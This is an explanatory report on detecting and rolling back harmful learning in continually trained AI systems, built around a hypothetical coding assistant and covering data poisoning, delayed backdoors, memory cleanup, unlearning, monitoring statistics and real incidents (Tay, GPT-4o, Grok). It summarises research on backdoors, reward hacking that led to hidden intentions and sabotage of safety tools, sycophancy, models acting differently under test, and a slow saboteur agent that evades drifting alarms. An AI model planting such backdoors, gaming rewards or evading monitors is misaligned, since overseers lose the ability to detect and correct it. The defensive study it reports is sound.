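Losing the optimizer state may do little damage. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) reports an experiment that repeatedly interrupted the training of a small GPT-2 language model. When the researchers restored everything after each interruption, the model ended up as good as one trained without a break, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 24.86. When they dropped the optimizer state at each of many short interruptions, perplexity rose to 25.61. A company that rolled back once or twice a year could probably accept an increase of that size.

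Large models can be more sensitive. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an account of training the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, reports that sudden jumps in training error typically come from particular combinations of data and optimizer state. The worst jumps sometimes lowered test scores to nearly the level of random guessing. Ling's developers skip the affected update and use the same data again later. If the damage a batch does depends on when it is used, inspecting the batch alone won't always show whether it caused the problem.

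Complete training state can include many items. *CropCop* (2026) describes an image classifier for plant health, trained in sessions of limited length. Each save held ten items, including the position in the data, the state of the random-number generators and a fingerprint of the configuration. The aim was to keep an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment". *360Brew* (2025), on a large recommendation model, reports saving the weights, optimizer state and position in the data together.

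Systems that learn in stages often have still more to save. Many keep a replay buffer, a selection of old examples that they mix into new training so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier. Some also keep an earlier copy of the model as a reference. AI Engineer points out that both can change after a round of training, and that restoring old weights doesn't change them back. CodeBot could therefore relearn Monday's fault from its replay buffer even after the company had deleted Monday's feedback from the main data. The recorded position in the data can also be wrong, because some software counts a batch as used when it hands the batch over, which may be before the model has finished learning from it.

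Personal adapters are closely tied to the weights they were trained on. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a 35-megabyte adapter that attaches to particular layers of a phone's language model. The phone's next model has fewer layers, most of them of a different type, so the old adapter doesn't fit. A rollback of a few days wouldn't change the model's structure, but it could still cause a mismatch. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 further on four subjects in turn. An adapter made for the original model performed worse on all four later versions than on the original, though each version still did better with it than with no adapter. Xu and colleagues didn't test newer adapters on older weights, the combination a rollback would produce, but there is no obvious reason to expect a better fit.

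Mismatched parts can also lead investigators to misidentify a fault. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) compares the internal states that a small model stored during training with those it produced anew. About 90% of the difference disappeared when both sets came from the same checkpoint.

### Old weights with new memories

A company can restore Sunday's copy of the memory store along with Sunday's weights, but its customers then lose every note made since. The alternative is to remove the bad notes and keep the rest.

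*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents remove or correct harmful content in their memory. In its opening example, a supplier's document contains a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the expiry date, and in July it sends money to an account that is no longer in use. The benchmark has 310 cases, which were run on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. The harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. When asked to clean up, the agents removed or corrected the bad note and kept all the good ones in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed that rate by as much as 41.3 percentage points. The agents in these tests learned only through memory, not through changes to their weights.

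*memorywire* (2026) compares seven ways of cleaning a store that contains 30 planted entries. Its score rewards removing the bad entries, keeping the useful ones and stopping the bad ones from coming back, so wiping the whole store and doing nothing both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements. These results support recording where each note came from, though that would help less with CodeBot, whose bad notes came from ordinary work with trusted programmers.

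Deleting the original note may not be enough either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can bring deleted content back.

### Finding the last good checkpoint

People may notice a fault long after its cause, so a company has to work out which checkpoint predates the cause. If it can reproduce the fault in a test, it can run the test on a checkpoint halfway through the suspect period, discard the half that doesn't contain the change, and repeat. A company that saves a checkpoint every half hour has 672 after two weeks, and it can find the first one that fails with ten tests. This assumes that it kept them all and that the fault, once present, stays.

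An unwanted behaviour can begin months before its cause is found, as happened with a series of frozen OpenAI models, each trained partly on earlier models' outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff investigated complaints about GPT-5.1's manner in November 2025 and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, which seemed harmless. Some months later GPT-5.4 used the word even more, and a second investigation found a link to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins. In training, responses had scored higher for sounding nerdy when they used metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to the model's other responses.

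Rolling back one release from GPT-5.4 would not have removed its habit of mentioning goblins. Answers mentioning goblins had also entered the training data for later models, and restoring old weights would not have removed them from that data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress it.

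### Poison that shows no effect at first

Even a careful search finds only the first checkpoint that shows the symptom, and the cause may be in an earlier one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little or no effect on its own can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off, once clean data is added.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word, and the copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never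 otherwise.

The same thing happened with more worrying material. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating on a test, with an instruction that asked it to cheat. They then gave it unrelated questions under the same instruction and counted the misaligned answers, meaning those that were broadly harmful or hostile to people's interests. After training on the cheating examples alone, 6.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When four fifths of the training examples were ordinary ones, the rate under the cheating instruction rose to 15.7%, but the rate under a normal instruction stayed at 4.5%.

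Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always contain both the number task and the name Michael, so training can link German to either. It mostly links German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation. They put this into a simple formula for *L*, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when someone uses the name:

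*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is the similarity between the clean and poisoned data, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 with no clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples, and 0.76 with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03, which is consistent with the German experiment, where unrelated data produced no backdoor.

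Suppose someone slips poisoned examples into CodeBot's feedback on 1 June, and a backdoor appears on 20 June after weeks of honest feedback that resembles them. The 19 June checkpoint passes the company's tests, so the company restores it and resumes training on the honest feedback. The backdoor may then return. Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean data in one training run, so nobody has shown that this happens when clean data follows poisoned data. They also used small models and poisoned data they had made themselves. A checkpoint from before the first suspect data is still safer than one from just before the first symptom. If nobody can identify the suspect data, the last fully tested release is a reasonable fallback, though its tests may also have missed the fault.

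### Restoring an agent in the middle of a job

Restoring an agent is also difficult because it has usually done part of a task when something goes wrong. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and tested five of them. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's conversation and progress, Hermes and Cline save the project files it is working on, and E2B saves an entire virtual machine, including running programs. The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each system and returned every run to one randomly chosen checkpoint. The language model was frozen, so the results concern an agent's working state and not its weights.

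Researchers have described five ways a correctly restored checkpoint can still leave an agent in a situation that could not have arisen without the rollback.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent's record says a file has passed a check, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The conversation says the tests passed, but the code dates from before the repair | 28.2% |
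| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| Repeating a step gives a different result | A random test finds a defect the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
| The agent loses the record of something it did | It creates a second password for a cloud service, and nobody keeps track of the first | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues used a broad test, counting any difference that could change the outcome of the task, so the high figures don't mean that two thirds of rollbacks cause harm. All the cases in which parts of the system were restored to different moments came from Hermes and Cline. Cline lets users restore the files without the conversation, and Hermes rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation. E2B avoided both this problem and omitted state because it saves everything in the machine at once, but its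 snapshots can't include a bank's records or another company's mail server.

The last figure is low mainly because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects through an outside service. Wu and colleagues built 96 tasks that did, such as making payments and sending messages, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. When the agent acted before saving, recovery went wrong in 90 tasks, typically because the agent repeated the action. Saving first didn't help, as recovery then went wrong in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. Wu and colleagues recommend support from outside the agent, such as a payment service that recognises a repeated request and ignores it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related defence, ACRFence, which records irreversible actions so that a restored agent doesn't blindly repeat them.

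### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only what the system does next, so the unsafe code already in customers' programs stays there. To repair it, CodeBot's maker needs a log showing which version wrote which code for whom. The maker could then search everything CodeBot wrote between Monday morning and the rollback, tell the customers affected and offer a corrected version. Correcting the code can't restore the secrecy of customer data that an attacker has already read over an unprotected connection.

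A rollback can make repairs harder. In Wu and colleagues' example, the lost password still works, but the restored agent has no record of it. A company should therefore save a copy of the faulty system, including its memory and action logs, before replacing it.

### Removing only the bad learning

A rollback discards everything the system learned after the checkpoint, so a company might prefer to remove only the influence of particular data, which researchers call machine unlearning. The most dependable method is to return to a checkpoint from before the system trained on that data and retrain it on the rest of the later data.

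*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that returning to a checkpoint and repeating the training can remove chosen examples exactly. During training, the system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each learning step. To remove some examples, it returns to a checkpoint from before their first use and repeats the training with those examples blanked out. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate run of the same procedure in every weight and in the optimizer state. A company has to set up the logging before training, because nobody can reconstruct these details afterwards.

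The method saves little time when the bad examples are scattered. If *m* of them lie at random positions in the training sequence, on average about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the training has to be repeated, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first one. That is half the training for one bad example and 95% for 20. In the test on the 2.8-billion-weight model, removing a random 5% of the data took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. Removing bad data from a single recent afternoon would be much faster.

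Retraining also works only if the company can identify the bad data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the data puts the backdoor into the new model. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that a clean-up that caught 90% of their original 5,000 poisoned examples could still fail, because their model learned the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones.

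When a system learns from its users, leaving out one day's data and retraining does not remove all of that day's effects. Programmers' feedback on Tuesday was about code that CodeBot wrote with Monday's faulty weights. Retraining without Monday's data would still include that feedback, although without the fault CodeBot would have written different code and received different feedback.

A cheaper alternative is to adjust the current weights so that the model stops showing the unwanted learning. This keeps most of the good learning but is much less reliable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds that most methods suppress the unwanted output and none reliably matches retraining without the data. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) notes that a few rounds of further training can bring "unlearned" knowledge back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a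 method that resists this better than several others but still falls short of retraining.

That weakness matters especially for a system that never stops training. Tests of relearning often retrain the model on the data it was supposed to forget. This is a harsh test for a frozen model, but it is close to normal use for CodeBot, because programmers would keep accepting code that runs without a certificate check.

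### What users lose

For most faults in the weights, a company will have to restore an earlier checkpoint, and its users will lose some of the useful things the system has learned since. The programmers who made the most corrections to CodeBot will lose the most, and they will have to decide whether to repeat that work for a product that may be rolled back again.

Some of the lost learning may have made the system safer. For example, the prototype assistant that Fallah and colleagues trained during use became much harder to attack. Restoring its first checkpoint would undo that gain, and attackers might notice before customers did. A company should therefore rerun its safety tests on the old checkpoint before releasing it, and include tests for attacks discovered since the checkpoint was saved.

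An operator can recover some of the learning lost in a rollback by training the restored checkpoint on the later feedback that looks sound. The result is a new version that needs testing like any other. If the old checkpoint had already been trained on some of the poisoned data, honest feedback of a similar kind might activate the poison's effects.

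## How quickly harmful learning can be detected

How much users lose in a rollback depends partly on how soon someone notices the fault. CodeBot's maker learned of the missing certificate checks from a customer after 51 hours. The company could have checked for faults sooner and in other places, starting with the feedback it was about to train on. The times in the table are rough estimates for a system like CodeBot.

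| What the company watches | Earliest warning | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming training data | Before the update | Harmful data that looks harmless |
| The change in the weights | When training ends | Changes nobody can interpret, and anything learned through memory |
| Internal features | Minutes after training | Features nobody knows to look for |
| Scores on fixed tests | Minutes to hours after training | Whatever the tests leave out |
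| Live outputs | Seconds to days after release | Rare harms, and mistakes the checker misses |
| User reports | Days to months after release | Faults that users like or can't see |

### How little training it takes

Most experiments on harmful learning train a model once, freeze it and then test it. They show the effect of one round of further training, which may differ from the effect of hundreds of small rounds.

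Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier experiments in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary training on school maths problems substantially reduced the safety of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful material did.

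Some other experiments found less damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 ordinary examples each, then scored their answers to dangerous requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one standard set of requests, the average scores stayed between 1.0 and 1.1. After training on 1,000 examples altered to weaken refusals, they rose to between 2.1 and 2.8, although a content filter had flagged none of the examples. One of the three models was the same Llama model that lost much of its safety after training on maths problems in the *RefusalGuard* experiment, so the data or the training settings presumably explain the different results. Even if a month of one kind of feedback had done no damage, CodeBot's maker therefore couldn't assume that more of it would be safe.

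Memory can do similar harm without any change to the weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that accumulated memories of earlier tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Particular experiences can trigger such a decline, so it may be sudden.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. When a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, the model became mildly misaligned on unrelated questions. With insecure code, this happened only when three quarters of the examples were bad. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money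 rob a bank.

The researchers could also reverse the effect. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the general misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. If CodeBot were retrained in a similar way, it could pass a general safety test again while still writing code with the original flaw.

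Cursor's Composer learned to game its score, which looked like a product fault, but such gaming might sometimes be a sign of something worse. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, in which a model trained in real coding environments began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Cursor has not reported any of these behaviours.

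### Watching the data and the weights

Screening the data gives the earliest warning, because a company can discard a bad batch before it affects any user. Screening works well for openly harmful text, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Sometimes text is harmful to train on even though its meaning is harmless. In research that Anthropic published, a model learned to prefer owls by training on sequences of numbers from another model that preferred owls. Misalignment can pass from one model to another in the same way, but only if both started from the same base model. A company that trained CodeBot on the output of earlier CodeBots would meet that condition.

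In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether capable models could read a batch of data and predict its effect. They used more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless cases, Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%, about as accurate as random guessing.

The paper's own method did better and was right 69.7% of the time. A model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often that kind of failure followed earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained already is to it. If the method were equally accurate on good and bad batches, CodeBot's maker, which runs about five updates a day, would reject one or two good batches daily and let through three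 in ten of the bad ones. The method is useful for deciding which batches to examine more closely, but too inaccurate to control the updates by itself.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes subtracting the model's old weights from its new ones and using a standard technique to find the few directions in which the model changed most. A monitor can then measure how strongly each request moves the model's internal activity along those directions. This requires no examples of the bad behaviour, so it might catch a fault that nobody had anticipated. But every update changes CodeBot, usually for good reasons, so somebody would have to work out what each new direction meant before the next update arrived.

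Internal features are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features (2.1 million in this case). One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text by morally questionable characters. It was already substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. It was also more active in a model that had learned reward hacking and scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

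This is the best evidence so far that an alarm could sound before the behaviour appears. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it readily and compared models before and after a short period of training. Longer training might change the models' internal activity enough to require other tools, which is a serious problem for a system that never stops training.

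### Tests, live outputs and complaints

A company can run fixed tests on each new version before release. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for misalignment during training. The assessment found several problems, including a tendency to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. Testing a model as its weights change can therefore find faults, though Anthropic did this here before anyone was using the model.

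Good safety scores may not last. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes automated safety audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not test whether the measured improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the researcher Stephanie Chan says that current safety evaluations cost too much to repeat continually. Chan suggests relying more on checks that run during use, including probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes perform about as well as classifiers built from language models, at a fraction of the cost. Nobody had yet applied them to continual learning, and Chan thinks they probably won't be enough.

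Checks on live outputs can be very fast. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend sending every tool call and outgoing message through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't disable, which can block a forbidden action before it has any effect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) presents a method for detecting when a model starts making things up partway through an answer. The method raised an alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector, but these figures leave out the cases it missed. Both checks work on individual actions or answers, whether or not the model is learning.

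Detecting a change in the system's overall behaviour takes longer, because someone has to collect enough outputs and decide which are wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that operators often don't know the right answers while a system is running, so they watch for shifts in what users ask or what the model predicts. On CodeBot's bad Monday, the questions wouldn't have changed, and the share of accepted suggestions would have gone up.

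User reports are usually the slowest signal, but they can reveal a fault that no one thought to test for. They are hard to turn into a failure rate because, as Pan and colleagues point out, incident reports seldom include how much people used the system. Ten complaints would be alarming if they came from 1,000 conversations but might be normal if they came from ten million.

### When every user has a different system

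Harmful learning is harder to detect if each user's copy learns separately. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that one test at release can't describe such a system, because it covers only the copies' common starting point. After that, each copy encounters different users and tasks, and what it does affects what it encounters next. For example, a copy of CodeBot that gives a security researcher good answers about software flaws will get more questions about them, and will become less like a copy that builds shopping websites.

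Testing every copy after every update would show whether any had learned something harmful, but would take too many tests to be practical. If a million users each had their own CodeBot, a daily test of 200 questions would take 200 million test conversations a day.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest studying a system's "trajectory", the path it takes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories in a sandbox. They could script the inputs, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose its own next task. At intervals they would pause the learning, test each copy and record how it had changed. The results would show how often ordinary use leads to dangerous behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need.

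The same histories could then train a monitor to forecast how a deployed copy's behaviour will change, based on the copy's current state and upcoming inputs. The monitor should also report when its forecasts are becoming unreliable. If this worked, the monitor could give warning before harm occurred, and a circuit-breaker could then pause learning or roll it back.

Sandbox testing could fail for two reasons. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in long-range weather forecasting. A single extra conversation might make two nearly identical copies of CodeBot behave very differently. The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox may never find the bad one. Good runs therefore can't rule out a danger, however many there are, though one bad run is enough to show that it exists.

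Pacchiardi and colleagues disagree with those who think existing output filters are enough, arguing that a learning system may acquire abilities and tendencies that the filters miss or catch too late. They concede that chaos and hidden patterns may be unavoidable in general-purpose systems, and say that only experiments can settle the question. Their proposal is, for now, a research programme. The one working predictor they cite forecasts how a model changes within a single session, which is much easier than forecasting months of changes to memory or weights.

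### The trade between false alarms and delay

When many users share one system, statisticians have a well-tested way to decide when a run of bad results means that something has changed. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends monitoring deployed language models much as factories monitor production. Each conversation gets a score, and an alarm sounds if the scores persistently depart from their usual pattern.

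A sensitive alarm reacts quickly but also sounds when nothing is wrong. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with random numbers whose average rises after the 500th by too little to see on a graph. With one threshold, the alarm sounded 60 observations after the change. Halving the threshold would have made it sound sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

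Their example uses the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. The test keeps a running total *W*, which starts at zero. After each observation *x*, the new total is

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)]),

where *f*₀(*x*) is the probability of that observation if nothing has changed and *f*₁(*x*) is its probability after the change. Evidence of a change raises the total and evidence against it lowers the total, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a chosen threshold.

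Suppose a grader, usually another language model, marks each sampled CodeBot conversation as a pass or a failure. Normally 1% fail, and a bad update raises this to 2%. Each failure adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693 to the total, and each pass subtracts about 0.010. Before the update the total keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards it rises by an average of

0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

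per conversation. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that developers also use to limit drift, and it shows how much information each conversation gives about the change.

The average delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(mean number of observations between false alarms) / information per observation.

If the company accepts one false alarm per million graded conversations, the detection delay is 13.8 ÷ 0.0039, or about 3,500 conversations. By then about 70 conversations will have failed, compared with the usual 35.

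| Change in failure rate | Conversations needed | At 1,000 graded an hour | At 100 graded an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 330 | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 1% to 2% | 3,500 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| 1% to 1.1% | 280,000 | 12 days | 4 months |

If CodeBot updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, a company grading 1,000 conversations an hour would detect the doubled failure rate an hour and a half before the next update. At 100 an hour, the company would detect it only after about seven more updates.

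These figures are somewhat cautious. The formula is most accurate when false alarms are extremely rare. In this example, a threshold of 13.8 would produce far fewer than one false alarm per million conversations. A company that tuned its threshold by simulation could probably cut the delay to around 2,000 conversations.

Accepting more false alarms doesn't speed up detection much. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it. If CodeBot's maker accepted a hundred times as many false alarms, it would detect the change only a third sooner. For the same reason, watching for many faults at once adds fairly little delay. With 100 monitors, the company could keep the total at one false alarm per million conversations by making each monitor's false alarms 100 times rarer,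 which would lengthen the delay by a third.

An alarm can also be too strict. *KAISEN* (2026) tests this kind of alarm on models that estimate patients' risk of disease. The alarm checked for a growing gap in performance between patients with commercial insurance and those on Medicaid or without insurance. In one group of patients, the strictest setting eliminated false alarms but lengthened the delay before detection, when a worsened model would still be scoring patients. Some runs with strict settings missed the change entirely, and the average delay excludes those runs.

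### When the alarm comes late or never

The calculation works badly for rare, severe harms. Suppose CodeBot deletes a customer's database in one conversation in 100,000, and an update doubles that rate. Detecting the change would take about 3.6 million graded conversations, or five months at 1,000 an hour. CodeBot would have deleted about 70 databases in those conversations alone. Pan and colleagues note that most failures by AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average failure rate can hide most of the risk. A company should investigate the first deleted database without waiting for a statistical pattern.

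The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but one customer's unusual project might produce 20 failures in an afternoon, enough to set off the alarm with no change in CodeBot. Pan and colleagues found this sort of clustering in records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode. For two of the four companies, the variance in monthly counts was two to three times what independent events would produce. A company can allow for clustering by raising the threshold, but detection then takes longer.

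Detecting slow drift depends on what the system is compared with. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned from one another through memory while some of the right answers kept changing. Alarm limits fixed at the start repeatedly set off false alarms because the agents were learning as intended. Limits based on the last 200 steps avoided these false alarms.

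The researchers then made one agent a saboteur, which answered up to 75% of questions with a useless stock phrase. The alarm easily caught the change when it happened over 10 steps. When the change took 800 steps, the alarm's moving limits shifted along with the agent's behavior, so the alarm mostly missed it, and the other agents' accuracy suffered more lasting damage. Helm and colleagues proved that a slow enough saboteur can evade any alarm with moving limits, up to some maximum amount of damage. They suspect that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage.

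CodeBot's maker could use fixed limits for protected behaviour, such as refusals, and moving limits for everything else, but the moving limits could still miss slow changes.

Imperfect graders can delay detection considerably. Suppose the grader catches 80% of CodeBot's failures but also wrongly fails 5% of good conversations. When the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%. Detecting that increase takes about 28,000 conversations, eight times as many as with a perfect grader.

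An alarm tuned for one version may also work poorly on a later one. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes alarm rules developed on GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A cumulative-sum rule detected 6 of 18 planned changes in the Llama conversations and 1 of 18 in the Gemma ones. A simpler rule detected 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed. Successive versions of CodeBot would be more alike than these models, though perhaps not after a year of updates.

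Finally, a model may behave differently when tested. If CodeBot's failure rate rises to 2% in real conversations but stays at 1% in tests, the alarm won't sound, however many tests the company runs. Grading real conversations avoids this problem, provided CodeBot doesn't also learn from the grades.

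## How quickly systems have been stopped or reverted in practice

After someone notices a fault, a company still has to decide what to do and do it. Companies seldom publish when staff first saw a problem or when someone ordered a stop, so some of the times below are ranges. Of the systems in these incidents, only Microsoft's Tay learned from its users while in use. One was ordinary trading software, and the rest were language models that weren't learning from their users. The timelines show how fast people act, but they provide little evidence of how hard it is to restore a system that has been learning.

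### Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, intending it to learn from conversations with its target audience of 18- to 24-year-olds. Users soon got it to post racist messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, at first to make "adjustments", according to BBC's *Tay*. That Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised and said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

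The 16 hours include the time taken to notice the posts, decide what to do about them and carry out that decision. Silencing one Twitter account is quick, so the first two steps must have taken nearly all of the 16 hours.

As with CodeBot, a rollback would have worked only together with a learning pause. The shutdown also stopped some of the worst posts, which those two measures would have missed because users had told Tay to repeat a sentence, and it could do that without learning anything.

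The shutdown lasted a week, until Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing on 30 March. Tay posted the same sentence repeatedly until the company took it down again. A shutdown plan therefore also has to cover how to keep the system offline while engineers work on it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is unusually well documented. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the timeline and explains why the company's tests missed the model's sycophancy. GPT-4o was a frozen model that OpenAI occasionally replaced with a retrained version, as it did in the April update.

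The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and others meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

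OpenAI checked the model in four ways before release. The model did well on fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. A small group of ordinary users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Expert testers also spent time talking to it, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the good results, despite the testers' vague concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

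Some people inside OpenAI had noticed something before the release, contrary to the usual account that nobody noticed until the public did, but the company released it anyway. Better detection might not have helped much without a rule for what to do when testers and measurements disagreed. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well, and will add tests for flattery.

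The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm within hours, because changing the prompt doesn't require deploying different model weights.

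The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, which OpenAI says was to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. According to an update from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, free users had the old version back overnight and paying users would get it later on Tuesday (The Decoder, 2025). For part of that time, free and paying users could therefore get answers from different versions of ChatGPT.

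OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to notice the problem, less than one day to decide to roll back, and about one day to carry out the rollback. It needed to go back only one version, and that version had already been in public use. The operator of a continually learning system might not have that advantage. If GPT-4o had changed every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, it would have gone through about 24 versions between the start of the release and the end of the rollback.

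### Grok's instructions and Grok's images

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, brought back an old set of instructions. Grok's weights had not changed, but it soon began posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, which puts the stop at about 3 p.m.

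If "morning" means any time between 6 a.m. and noon, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to notice the problem, much of it overnight. Deciding what to do and stopping it took another 3 to 9 hours. By experimentally removing parts of the instructions, xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok not to worry about offending people and another that told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore amplified whatever extremism was already in a thread. It used those posts as context for its replies and did not learn from them in any lasting way.

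xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions. An older set of weights would have followed the bad instructions too, or at least nobody had reason to expect otherwise. The same was true of the Claude Code faults in the spring of 2026.

In the next Grok incident, the delay came after the problem was widely known. Around the end of December 2025, X faced a public outcry because users were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X first responded officially on 3 January, after nearly a week of backlash. X blamed users and threatened to suspend their accounts, but announced no change to Grok.

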